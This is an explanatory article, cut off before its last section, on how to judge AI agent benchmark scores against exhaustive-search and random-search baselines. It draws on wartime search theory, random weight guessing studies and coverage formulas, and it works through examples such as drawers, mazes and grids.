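# Calibrating Agent Benchmarks Against Exhaustive-Search and Coverage Baselines

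## Why an agent's score needs a blind-search baseline

A blind-search baseline is the score that a searcher with no idea where the goal is gets on a test of AI agents, under the same rules and with the same number of actions as the agents. Evaluators need this baseline because an agent can reach a goal either by working out where it is or by trying one thing after another until something works, and both methods may earn the same score.

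If an object is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers and an agent may open eight, a program that opens the first eight in order finds the object 80% of the time. An agent that also scores 80% may have reasoned about which drawers to open, or it may have opened them in order like the program. Its score is therefore not evidence of skill, though it doesn't prove a lack of skill either. If only two drawers may be opened, the program's score falls to 20%, so an agent that still scores 80% must be using information about where the object is.

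A second program picks a drawer at random each time, without tracking which ones it has opened. It finds the object with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. An agent that scores 70% beats this program but loses to the first, which simply opens eight different drawers. A comparison with "random" can therefore make an agent look better than it is, so choosing the trivial searcher needs as much care as choosing the test.

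### The basic terms

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment, such as a game, a website or a folder of code, and acts in it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the starting position to scoring. Many environments return a number called the reward after each action, and an episode's score is then usually the sum of its rewards.

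A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has observed. "Open the lowest-numbered closed drawer" is a policy, and so is the behaviour of a large language model connected to a web browser. The search space is the set of N distinct places, states, action sequences or answers among which the goal lies. The budget, B, is the number of steps, attempts or submissions the rules allow before scoring. In the drawer task, N is 10 and B is 8, so the coverage ratio B/N is 0.8.

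A blind searcher is a policy that uses no clues about where the goal is, although it may remember what it has already tried. The floor is the score of the strongest blind searcher run under the same budget and rules as the agent. For the drawers, the floor is 80%. The program that doesn't keep track of which drawers it has opened scores 57% because it is a weaker blind searcher.

### From doing nothing to mapping the states

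The weakest baseline is an agent that does nothing. It can't find a hidden object, but some benchmarks still give it points. In a task that awards a point for each time step a pole stays upright, it earns a few points before the pole falls. It also passes a test that checks a file for errors if the file had none to begin with.

The next baseline is the random agent, which picks each action uniformly at random and remembers nothing. It needs only the list of legal actions. It does tolerably well in the drawer task, where every action is a fresh guess at the answer. It does much worse when it has to move around, because it doubles back and lingers near the start. Frost and Stone (2001) warn in *Review of Search Theory*, a report for the U.S. Coast Guard, that completely random movement can cover an area so unevenly that the chance of detection falls below what the standard random search formula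 predicts.

A searcher that guesses without repeats differs from memory-free random search only in keeping a list of what it has tried. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) describes memory-free random search as a randomised form of exhaustive search that lacks such a list. In the drawer task, keeping the list raises the score from 57% to 80%.

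A sweep covers the space without repeats in a fixed order, such as parallel lanes across a field. With ten drawers side by side, it gains nothing over guessing without repeats. Suppose instead that the drawers are spread along a corridor, the agent starts at the first one, and each step to a neighbouring drawer and each opening counts as one action. A sweep uses its knowledge of the layout to open all ten in 19 actions. A searcher without that knowledge, visiting the drawers in random order, uses most of its 19 actions walking and typically opens three or four.

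Often the searcher is not given a layout. A state-graph explorer builds its own by recognising states it has visited and recording which actions it has tried in each. It then goes to the nearest untried action. In a building of unmarked rooms, it would recognise when a door led back to a room it had already visited, then walk to the nearest unopened door. It examines its observations closely, but only to determine whether it has been in a state before.

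The ranking of these searchers can change with the environment. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), an introduction for search-and-rescue planners, points out that a regular search pattern has to move with its target. A grid flown over a fixed patch of sea while the life raft drifts can easily do worse than random search. The same can happen to a sweep in a game whose goal moves. An evaluator who wants an accurate baseline has to run several blind searchers and use the best result.

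### Where search ends and reasoning begins

The Coast Guard document divides clues into positive ones, such as debris from the missing vessel, and negative ones, such as an area that searchers have covered without finding anything. This distinction also gives a convenient definition of a blind agent, which may use only the negative clues from its own failures. A policy that tries the red door first because it has seen a red key isn't blind, because it is using a positive clue.

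The formal version of the drawer task also separates blind search from reasoning from clues. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) describes a search for a target in one of several "cells or boxes", which the searcher examines in a sequence of looks. Each cell j has a prior probability of holding the target. A detection function b(j,k) gives the chance of finding the target by the k-th look in cell j if it is there, and a cost function c(j,k) gives the resources those k looks use. In the drawer task, every prior is 0.1, one look in the right drawer is certain to reveal the object, and each look uses one unit of budget. Blind search leaves the priors equal until a look comes up empty, while reasoning from clues makes them unequal before the search begins.

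The same task also shows how a large search budget hides skill. Suppose a label on one of the ten drawers raises the probability that the target is inside to one half, and the other nine drawers share the rest equally. With one opening, an agent that understands the label succeeds 50% of the time, against 10% for a blind searcher. With eight openings, the same agent succeeds 89% of the time, against 80%, so its lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 9 even though its skill hasn't changed.

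Some policies are hard to classify as blind or informed. A program that clicks large, bright objects before dull ones is given no hints about the particular game, but its click order reflects an assumption about where game designers tend to put things. It is not blind by the definition used here, because its priors are unequal. It may still be a useful comparison if the evaluator lists it separately from the floor.

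### Random search as a wartime yardstick

People judged organised search against random search before AI benchmarks existed. Search theory began in 1942 in the U.S. Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which had to find German submarines in the Atlantic with too few ships and aircraft. The physicist Philip Morse headed the group, and its first technical report, in May 1942, was on submarine search. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined in 1943 and, with a few colleagues, turned the scattered results into a coherent theory. His 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, was secret at first, but he published the theoretical parts openly in 1956 and 1957. Later searchers used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

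Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, explains the baseline with a bookcase. Someone looking for one title glances here and there, follows up a few false alarms and returns to glancing. Experiments showed that the chance of success over time follows the curve for random search, at an effective rate of 100 to 200 books a minute when the books are in no order. Morse compares this with an imagined search in which the eyes move smoothly over the shelves and never cover the same spot twice. When the search effort is just enough to cover the area once, the orderly search is certain to find the target, while the random search finds it about 63% of the time. The random search fails the other 37% of the time because it covers some places more than once and misses others.

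The U.S. Coast Guard document calls random search a "benchmark or baseline" for organised techniques and treats its curve as the lower bound on what planners should expect of them. The upper bound is a parallel sweep with a perfect sensor, which detects everything within a set distance and nothing beyond it. Random search needs nearly twice as much effort as this sweep to reach a 79% chance of detection.

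An agent's score can be compared with the same two bounds. A score between the random searcher's and the sweep's may reflect only how orderly the agent's search is. If the goal is equally likely to be anywhere, order alone can't raise the score above the sweep's, so a reliably higher score must come from information about where the goal is.

Comparing an agent's score with a blind-search baseline is informative only if the budget is too small to search the whole space. A "uniformly optimal" search plan maximises the estimated chance of success at every moment. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that, for stationary targets, the true chance of detection under such a plan approaches one as search time grows without limit. Success after a long enough search is therefore weak evidence that the searcher had good information.

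### Random guessing against published benchmarks

The problem arose in machine learning in the 1990s, when researchers were proposing new ways to train recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry an internal state forward. The new methods were meant to help these networks remember an early input over a long sequence, and researchers compared them on a handful of standard tasks. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) called a task "trivial" if random search over the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could solve it quickly. They showed that several of the standard tasks were trivial, then presented their own method, LSTM, on a problem that random search could not solve quickly.

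The fuller study is *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, 1999), a manuscript that appeared as a book chapter in 2001. It undercut the results of earlier papers, some of which Yoshua Bengio had co-written. Without any learning, a program repeatedly fills a small network with random weights between −100 and 100 until the network classifies all 100 training sequences correctly. The program then tests that network on 100 new sequences. In every simulation, the successful networks classified at least 99% of the new sequences correctly, so they had not merely fitted the training set.

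| Task | Random guessing, mean number of guesses | Published result for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Latch: hold one bit through noise | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Two-sequence problem, three informative inputs | about 68,000 | 2,900 trials |
| Parity, clean inputs | 2,906 | about 3,400 trials, with 12% error |
| Parity, noisy inputs | 41,400 | similar to clean inputs |
| Tomita grammar 1 | 182 | 23,000–46,000 sequences |
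| Tomita grammar 2 | 1,511 | 77,000–200,000 sequences |
| Tomita grammar 4 | 13,833 | 46,000–210,000 sequences |

(The Tomita grammars are small sets of rules that decide which strings of two symbols are valid.)

The latch result follows the same pattern as the drawer task. The network has three adjustable numbers, and a solution needs little more than the right sign for each, which leaves eight combinations. Random guessing would take eight tries on average, close to the six that the experiment needed. Counting the combinations would have shown that random guessing could solve the benchmark before anyone ran a training method on it.

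The Tomita rows make random guessing look somewhat better than it is. The published figures are counts of training sequences, while random guessing is counted in guesses, each of which can use up to a hundred sequences. A guess usually uses far fewer, because an experimenter can discard a bad one at its first error, but random guessing's lead on grammar 4 is still less secure than it looks from the raw numbers. The latch comparison doesn't have this problem, since both methods are measured in trials.

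Schmidhuber and colleagues drew their practical advice from two cases where random guessing did badly. Noise raised the number of guesses needed to solve parity more than tenfold, and real-valued patterns made the two-sequence problem harder for guessing than for the best published method. Guessing works when a large share of all possible weight settings solve the task, and that share shrinks when the task requires many weights or precise ones. The researchers recommend random guessing as a first test of any new benchmark, and they recommend designing benchmarks on which it fails. They also found that how well guessing does depends on the network. Removing one set of connections from a larger network cut the number of guesses needed for noise-free parity from 2,797 to 250.

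Two decades later, researchers were still reporting state-of-the-art results on tasks that random guessing could solve. Oller and colleagues generated 10,000 untrained networks for each of three simple designs and tested them on popular control tasks. On CartPole, where a program must balance a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the random networks of the simplest design solved the task, so random guessing would be expected to succeed within about 33 attempts. On Pendulum, from the same collection, the best random network averaged −635 when a solution needed about −140, so the method separates easy tasks from harder ones.

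### The steps of calibration

Calibrating a benchmark against blind search takes six steps. The drawer task is small enough to show all of them.

1. Count the search space and the budget. There are ten drawers and eight openings, for a coverage ratio of 0.8.
2. Predict what blind searchers would score: 57% for the random agent and 80% for the sweep.
3. Run those searchers in the real environment, under the agent's own rules. The prediction assumes that the object is equally likely to be in any drawer. If whoever hides it favours the first few, the sweep will score above 80%, and the measured figure replaces the predicted one.
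4. Rescale the agent's score so that the floor counts as zero and a perfect score as one. An agent at 90% has covered half the distance from 80% to 100%, and its rescaled score is 0.5.
5. Report the raw score, the size of the space, the budget and every baseline result together, so that a reader can redo the arithmetic.
6. Judge whether the margin supports the claim. If the 90% comes from 18 successes in 20 episodes, a sweep would do at least as well about one time in five by luck alone, and the evaluator needs more episodes before crediting the agent with knowing anything about drawers.

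## Counting the search space and the budget

The rules of the drawer task give both numbers needed for the coverage ratio, ten drawers and eight openings. Few real benchmarks are this simple. A web task may specify a limit of 30 clicks but not the number of pages reachable within that limit, and a game may have far more possible move sequences than distinct positions. An evaluator usually has to work out N, and sometimes B as well.

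### Four ways of counting

Area is a suitable measure of the search space when the searcher moves and sees its surroundings. Search effort is then the length of the searcher's path times the sweep width W, the effective width of the strip it observes. The coverage ratio C is search effort divided by area. A robot that sees a strip 5 metres wide and drives 1,000 metres through a field of 10,000 square metres has a coverage ratio of 0.5. The same method works along a line. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task called HillSearch, in which an agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. Each query gives the curve's height at one point. If the highest peak can be noticed only from within a quarter of a unit on either side, each query covers half a unit, and 20 evenly spaced queries cover the whole line.

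Counting distinct states works well for games, websites and simulated homes, where each action moves the agent from one situation to another. A state includes everything that affects what happens next, so a maze with a locked chest has more states than cells, because standing in a cell with the key differs from standing there without it. A searcher has to try actions as well as visit places, so the number of state-action pairs, S states times A actions, is often more useful.

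If the searcher can't recognise states, it can only work through action sequences. With A actions available at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences, so three actions over 50 steps give about 7 × 10²³.

When the score depends only on what the agent submits, the size of the search space is the number of possible answers. An agent may browse a website for 50 steps before choosing one of four options, but a program can skip the browsing and pick one, so the search space has size four. The budget B is then the number of submissions, which is often one.

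Several of these counts may apply to one benchmark, and they can differ greatly. Because the strongest blind searcher sets the floor, the evaluator should compute every count that applies and examine most closely the one with the highest coverage ratio.

### The worst case

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always has the same result. If there are A actions to choose from at each step and an episode lasts T steps, there are A^T possible action sequences. Exhaustive search shuffles these sequences, plays half of them, one per episode, and keeps the one that earned the most reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that this search has at least an even chance of finding the best sequence within T × A^T/2 steps, with A^T/2 rounded up.

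For any algorithm, there is an environment where it saves at most one episode's worth of steps compared with exhaustive search. The proof uses tree-shaped environments, in which no two action sequences lead to the same state and only one sequence earns a reward, on its last step. Each failed episode therefore rules out only one sequence.

Real environments are rarely like this. Laidlaw and colleagues used a program to list every state in 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen video games and small grid worlds. For the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps to find the best play over the first 50 steps of the game. PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms, each found it in under 1.5 million.

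Part of that gap comes from rewards along the way, which guide a learner but don't help a blind searcher. The rest comes from many sequences leading to the same state, which can greatly shorten a blind search. Going up and then right usually ends on the same square as going right and then up. A searcher that recognises the square needs to try each action there only once. It therefore needs at most one episode of T steps for each state-action pair, or S × A × T steps in total.

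In those of the 155 environments where PPO found the best play, the worst-case formula typically missed PPO's actual number of steps by a factor of about 70 billion, while S × A × T typically missed by a factor of 20. S × A × T is thus a far better rough measure of size than a count of sequences, but it still predicts poorly which environments are harder than others. The paper proposes its effective horizon for that purpose.

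### A seven-move example

Suppose an attempt at a game lasts seven moves, with four possible actions at each move, and exactly one sequence wins. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences, so a random agent wins one attempt in 16,384. By the worst-case formula, an even chance of winning takes 7 × 8,192 = 57,344 steps.

Now suppose the game takes place in a building, and the player can reach only 50 rooms. That makes 200 state-action pairs. On each attempt, a state-graph explorer walks to a room with an untried action, tries it, and returns to the start. Every attempt tests at least one new pair, so 200 attempts, or 1,400 steps, are enough to test them all, including the winning move. In the same 200 attempts, a random agent has about a 1.2% chance of winning. A searcher that tries the sequences without repeats does no better, because it tries only 200 of the 16,384.

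A low win rate for random play therefore doesn't limit what a systematic explorer can achieve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. A level qualified only if a random policy would win it at most one time in 10,000. The seven-move game would meet that threshold, but a systematic explorer would still be certain to win it.

The explorer's advantage depends on being able to recognise a room and return to the start in few steps. If each reset takes a step, the total rises from 1,400 to 1,600. If the game allowed only 20 attempts, the explorer would have 140 moves, too few to test all 200 pairs, and it might never make the winning move.

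### Nominal and effective size

The nominal size of a search space is the number of possibilities that the rules imply. The effective size is the number that a blind searcher has to treat as different.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists 7 under "#States" for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. This is the number of values a single square can take, not the number of states of the puzzle. Seven values on each of 36 squares would make about 10³⁰ boards, but this far overcounts the states because the walls and targets never move. A 6 × 6 board with a wall around the edge, one player and one box has at most 240 states, because the player has at most 16 possible squares and the box has the remaining 15. In a larger puzzle with two identical boxes, swapping them doesn't change the state, so an evaluator who labels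 the boxes counts every arrangement twice.

The number of actions can be reduced in the same way. Some ARC-AGI-3 games accept a click on any pixel of a 64 × 64 image, which makes 4,096 actions in every state. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an explorer, built for a preview version of the benchmark, that groups touching pixels of the same colour and treats each group as one thing to click. An image with 20 groups therefore has 20 actions. The explorer also masks the status bar, which shows how many steps remain. Without the mask, the same position would look like a new state on each return, and the explorer would keep retesting actions it had already tried.

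Merging too much can make an explorer miss a solution. If it treats two parts of an object as one when they respond differently to a click, it may never make the winning click. If it merges two positions that look identical but differ in a hidden variable, it may rule out an action that would have worked later. The ARC Prize Foundation avoids the second problem when it maps its own levels because its software identifies a state by the hidden variables as well as the visible image, while an outside evaluator generally sees only the image.

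Choices that don't affect the result also inflate the nominal size. In MaxSatSearch, another task from JafariRaviz and colleagues, an agent sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible settings, but 80 of the 120 conditions are copies of one condition that depends on just four variables, so a random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting all 80. The effective size is therefore 16 if the target is two-thirds of the marks, and up to 32,768 if the target is full marks.

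When no one can list the states in advance, an evaluator can log them during trial runs until new ones stop appearing. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports such a count for conversations in which an agent fixes phone problems. Each state consisted of the kind of problem, whether it was fixed, anything preventing a fix, and the next check to make. The logs contained 69 distinct states, the last of which first appeared in conversation 1,542. A simpler description of the state had 108 possible values, but only 36 occurred. Such a count is a lower bound, because it includes only states that the logged agents reached. An agent that behaved differently reached states missing from the original data in 24 of 114 test conversations.

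### Units of budget

A benchmark may limit steps, resets, submissions, tool calls, tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) or wall-clock time. Often several limits apply at once, and the one reached first determines B.

An agent and its baseline can reach different limits first. The ARC-AGI-3 preview allowed eight hours at ten steps a second, shared among three games, or 96,000 steps per game. One competing system had to wait for a language model before each step and managed only about 4,000. Rudakov and colleagues capped every method at 4,000 steps for their main comparison, which is a fair way to compare how well each method uses its steps. But the cap understates the floor that a fast explorer sets under the preview's rules, which let it take all 96,000 steps. With the full eight hours, their explorer went from 19 solved levels to a median of 30. An evaluator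 in this position should report both figures.

The choice of unit can also affect which agent looks more efficient. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) tested agents on Coin Collector, where the agent must reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. Some agents guessed the missing connections and planned a whole route, while others planned only through rooms they had seen. Both kinds solved a similar share of the problems. The cautious agents had fewer failed attempts, but the guessers needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model when they had statistics about the usual layout.

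The budget explains why these agents' success rates differed so little. Huang and colleagues allowed one more attempt than the number of hidden connections, which is the most a logical agent could need. An agent that only eliminated one wrong guess per attempt would still finish within the budget. The numbers of failed attempts, model calls and tokens, which the paper reports separately, are more informative.

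Some effort doesn't count towards any limit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a reset in ARC-AGI-3 counts as an action. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own program to imitate a game and runs it locally, which also uses no actions. Such an agent could try thousands of sequences in its copy, then play only the one that worked in the real game. Its score would still reflect some understanding, because it would first have to learn enough about the game to write an accurate copy. But a count of actions would leave out most of its searching.

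Hidden retries are a more common problem. If a developer runs an agent eight times on each task and reports the best result, B is eight times what the rules suggest. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of retries on Sokoban puzzles. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, solved 16% of puzzles in one attempt and 47% at least once in eight. The larger GPT-OSS-20B solved 46% and 84%. If every puzzle were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the small model would have solved about 76% in eight attempts, rather than 47%. An evaluator therefore can't reliably correct for retries with a formula, and it is safer to give the baseline the same number of attempts.

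Running several attempts is fair if they share one budget. JafariRaviz and colleagues split 48 queries among up to four separate runs and kept the best result. On HillSearch, this raised the small model GPT-5 nano from 31% to 74% of the maximum reward without increasing the budget B.

### Coverage ratios for current benchmarks

The small mazes in the table below come from *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026). The agent can't see the maze and learns about walls by bumping into them. It has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave through the only exit. In Collaborative Battleship, from *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), an agent fires at ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board and may also ask a partner yes-or-no questions. In TreeSearch, the third task from JafariRaviz and colleagues, the agent looks for the highest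 reward in a tree and may query only the neighbours of nodes it has already explored.

| Benchmark | What N counts | N | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Maze, 3 × 3 | cells | 9 | 35 or 70 steps | 3.9 or 7.8 |
| AGI Maze, 3 × 3 | state-action pairs | about 108 | 35 or 70 steps | 0.32 or 0.65 |
| Collaborative Battleship | tiles | 64 | 40 shots | 0.63 |
| TreeSearch | nodes | 772 | 36 to 60 queries | 0.05 to 0.08 |
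| MaxSatSearch | all settings | 32,768 | 36 or 48 queries | about 0.001 |
| MaxSatSearch | cases of the main condition | 16 | 36 or 48 queries | 2.3 or 3.0 |

The maze has two very different ratios because the agent can pass through each cell at up to three stages: without the key, with the key, and with the treasure. That makes about 27 states, with four actions in each. Neither ratio quite fits a good explorer, which has only 24 possible walls to check in the simplest mazes, 12 between cells and 12 around the edge. This is because the walls in those mazes don't move when the agent picks up the key, and a wall between two cells blocks movement both ways. The explorer also spends steps walking between walls. Random walks found the way out of these mazes in 17% to 24% of attempts with 70 steps, and in 2% to 5% with 35. Potapov didn't run an explorer that keeps a map, so the floor is unknown,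 but with so few walls to check it is probably well above the random walk's score.

The Battleship ratio leaves out the 15 questions each player may ask. That is correct for a blind searcher, which doesn't use the clues the answers give about where the ships are. For the agents, the questions are a second budget, which limits some of them more than others. Grand and colleagues found that GPT-5 and human players asked about eight questions per game, while weaker models used nearly all 15.

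TreeSearch has a low coverage ratio, yet a program a few lines long earned at least 94% of the maximum reward. The program prefers to explore below nodes that have already given high rewards, so its search isn't blind. The coverage ratio measures how much of a space a searcher can check, but a searcher may need to check very little when it can follow rewards towards the goal.

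## Predicting a blind searcher's score

An evaluator can predict a searcher's score from its coverage ratio after specifying how the searcher distributes its effort. Search theory has formulas for the probability of detection, the chance that a search finds a target that is in the searched space. These formulas cover the perfect sweep, random search and several cases in between. If the searcher covers only part of the space where the goal might be, its expected score is the probability of detection multiplied by the chance that the goal is in that part.

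### Random search

For a path of length L through an area A, the search effort is Z = WL and the coverage ratio is C = WL/A, where W is the sweep width. The U.S. Coast Guard document derives the chance of success in four steps:

1. Cut the path into n equal pieces. Each piece has length L/n and sweeps an area of WL/n.
2. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that one piece finds it is WL/(nA), or C/n. The chance that the piece misses it is 1 − C/n.
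3. If the pieces lie independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ.
4. As n grows, this approaches e^(−C), so the probability of detection is 1 − e^(−C).

With C = 1, ten pieces give 65.1%, a hundred give 63.4%, and the limit is 63.2%.

The derivation rests on three assumptions. The target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. Parts of the path that are not close together are positioned independently of one another. The searcher always detects a target within W/2 of its path and never detects one farther away.

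Morse relaxes the last assumption by letting the sensor's chance of detection, p(x), vary with the distance x from the path, and he gets the same formula. Only the area under the p(x) curve matters, and that area is the sweep width W. In a random search, a sensor that detects everything within 1 metre on either side of the path therefore does as well as one that detects half of everything within 2 metres, since W is 2 metres for both.

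The formula needs a correction when the path consists of a few long legs. Forrest (1987), in the Naval Postgraduate School course notes *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, multiplies the chances that the individual legs miss. The exponential approximates this product accurately when each leg covers a small share of the area. Four independent legs that each sweep a quarter of the area find the target with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, while the exponential gives 63%.

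Errors in W can matter more. Morse reports that in the Second World War, the sweep width of radar planes hunting submarines was usually a half to a third of what the manufacturer claimed from laboratory tests. If an evaluator calculates C = 1 using a sweep width twice the true one, the predicted score is 63% when it should be 39%. Morse's remedy is to measure the sweep width by scattering T known targets evenly over a band of width D, sending a searcher down the middle, and counting the number n it finds. The sweep width is then nD/T. A robot that finds 20 of 60 objects in a band 15 metres wide has a sweep width of 5 metres.

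### Sweeps and imperfect sensors

For a perfect sweep, the probability of detection is min(1, C). For parallel lanes a distance s apart, C is W/s.

This formula fails when the searcher can't hold its course. For sweeps with gaps and overlaps, Forrest replaces W/s with 1 − e^(−W/s), the random search formula. The Coast Guard document's rule of thumb is to use the random curve once the standard deviation of the position error relative to the target reaches the sweep width. A simulated robot may drift off course if its wheels slip, but a program on a grid won't, because every move lands exactly.

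A sweep also does worse if its sensor sometimes overlooks a target within range. If each pass detects a target within range with probability M, a sensor with sweep width W must have a full field of view W/M wide. When C is at most M, the fields of view of neighbouring lanes don't overlap, and the probability of detection is still C. When C is larger, each point gets C/M passes on average, and the probability is 1 − (1 − M)^(C/M). This formula is exact when C/M is a whole number and slightly too high otherwise, because some points then get more passes than others. It also assumes that passes are independent. If the sensor can't detect a certain kind of object, extra passes won't help.

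A real sensor's chance of detecting a target usually falls gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at a fixed range. Koopman's inverse-cube model describes an observer in an aircraft looking for a ship's wake. The chance of noticing the wake at any instant is proportional to its apparent size, which falls roughly as the cube of its distance. For evenly spaced parallel lanes, the probability of detection is erf(C√π/2), where erf is the error function.

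| Searcher | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sweep | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep, M = 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Sweep, inverse-cube sensor | 47% | 79% | 99% |
| Sweep, M = 0.25 | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Random search | 39% | 63% | 86% |

The gap between the best and worst searchers is 37 percentage points at C = 1, but only 11 at C = 0.5 and 14 at C = 2. The choice of blind searcher therefore matters most when a benchmark's budget is just enough to cover the space once. The table also shows that order matters less when each look is unreliable. As M approaches zero, the sweep's curve approaches the random one.

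The inverse-cube figures are the least reliable. According to the Coast Guard document, rescue planners had used the model for about 50 years, but nobody had confirmed it for any real situation, and it is generally too optimistic for small objects and poor conditions. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003) recommended new experiments to measure sweep widths for rescue on land. The evaluator of an AI agent can run such experiments cheaply, so the inverse-cube curve is best kept for rough estimates.

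The formulas also give different results for retries. Two independent random searches with C = 0.5 each have together the same 63% chance of success as one search with C = 1. A perfect sweep that covers half the area and then restarts from the same place still has a 50% chance, because it covers the same half twice. If the searcher remembers where it stopped, the second attempt covers the other half and the total chance is 100%.

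### Separate candidates

When the candidates are drawers, passwords or possible answers, the evaluator counts tries instead of area. Suppose m of the N candidates are targets and the budget allows B tries.

A searcher that never repeats itself misses every target only if all m of them are among the N − B candidates it leaves untried. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − [(N − B)/N] × [(N − B − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − B − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)].

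A random agent has an m/N chance of finding a target on each try, so it finds at least one in B tries with probability 1 − (1 − m/N)^B.

With N = 100, m = 3 and B = 20, the first formula gives 1 − (80 × 79 × 78)/(100 × 99 × 98), or 49%. The second gives 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The results are close because a searcher that has tried few of the candidates rarely repeats one. With 60 tries, the figures are 94% and 84%.

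If the task requires all three targets, the chance of success in 20 tries drops to about 0.7% without repeats and 0.5% with them. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a task accepts any one of several solutions or requires every item on a list.

The average number of tries needed to find the first target is useful when a benchmark also rewards efficiency. If the searcher never repeats a candidate, this average is (N + 1)/(m + 1). Suppose the candidates are listed in the order the searcher will try them. The m targets divide the other N − m candidates into m + 1 groups, one before the first target, one after the last, and the rest in between. By symmetry, each group has (N − m)/(m + 1) members on average. The searcher goes through the first group and then makes one successful try, for an average total of (N + 1)/(m + 1). With 100 candidates and three targets, the average is 25.25 tries.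 If the searcher can repeat candidates, it is N/m, or about 33. With a single target, remembering failures nearly halves the average, from 100 tries to 50.5.

Both averages assume that the searcher can continue until it succeeds and that the targets don't move. If the environment picks new targets at random after every failure, past failures rule nothing out, so the searcher that avoids repeats does no better than the one that remembers nothing.

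A try can also fail on the right candidate, because a web page doesn't load or a test fails for reasons unrelated to the answer. Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, study a robot searching a set of sites. Suppose site i holds the target with probability pᵢ, and each time the robot looks there, it misses a target that is present with probability βᵢ. If the robot looks bᵢ times at each site i, it finds the target with probability Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − βᵢ^bᵢ). For example, if an object is in one of ten drawers and each look in the right drawer has a 50% chance of missing it, looking twice in every drawer finds it 75% of the time, while 20 looks in randomly chosen drawers find it 64% of the time.

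The order of the looks doesn't affect this sum, but it affects travel time, which counts towards the robot's budget. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that in at least one optimal plan, the robot makes all its looks at a site during one visit and takes the shortest route through the sites it has chosen. The proof requires that a direct trip between two sites be no longer than a detour through a third, which may not hold for a website whose pages lack direct links.

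Choosing the sites and the number of looks is NP-hard, even if all the sites lie on a line. For sites on a line, the paper gives an exact algorithm that is practical when the time budget is a modest whole number. In more complicated environments, an evaluator may be unable to calculate the strongest blind searcher's score and may have to use the score of the best one found so far.

### A 400-cell grid

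A 20 × 20 grid shows how far the area formulas are from what a program can achieve. The agent sees its own cell and the cell on either side of its direction of travel, a strip three cells wide. With a limit of 100 steps, its search effort is 300 cells, so C = 300/400 = 0.75. The formulas predict about 75% for an ideal sweep and 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%, for randomly placed legs.

A real sweep has to use some moves to turn between lanes. Suppose the agent starts at the left end of the second row, so that its first lane covers the top three rows. It crosses the grid in 19 moves, then takes three more to reach the next lane. Those three moves reveal only cells that it would see anyway when crossing that lane. After 100 moves, it has finished four lanes and seen 13 columns of the fifth, for a total of 279 cells and a 70% chance of success.

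Many grid environments also count turning on the spot as a step. Each lane change then takes five steps, and the agent sees only 255 cells, or 64%.

Searching along an edge also reduces coverage. If the agent can move sideways without turning but runs its first lane along the top wall, a third of that lane's strip lies outside the grid, so the agent covers 20 fewer cells and its chance of success falls from 70% to 65%.

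These losses depend on the shape of the view. An agent that sees the full 3 × 3 block around it loses nothing at the turns, because a move in any direction can reveal three new cells. If it starts diagonally next to a corner, it sees nine cells immediately and three more with each move. After 100 moves it has seen 309 cells, or 77%, slightly more than the formula predicts.

The random figure needs similar adjustments. Suppose the 100 steps make up five straight crossings, each along a randomly chosen row. A crossing away from the walls covers 15% of the grid, so Forrest's product gives 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. The top and bottom rows are less likely to be seen because each has a neighbouring row on only one side, which lowers the average to 54%. Both figures assume that the agent can jump from the end of one crossing to the start of the next. If it has to walk, it spends about seven steps on each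 change of row and has fewer left for crossings.

Morse ignores edge effects because his search areas are much larger than the sweep width. In a small room, where the agent may see a fifth of the floor at once, the evaluator should count cells as described above or run the sweep.

### Why a random walk does worse

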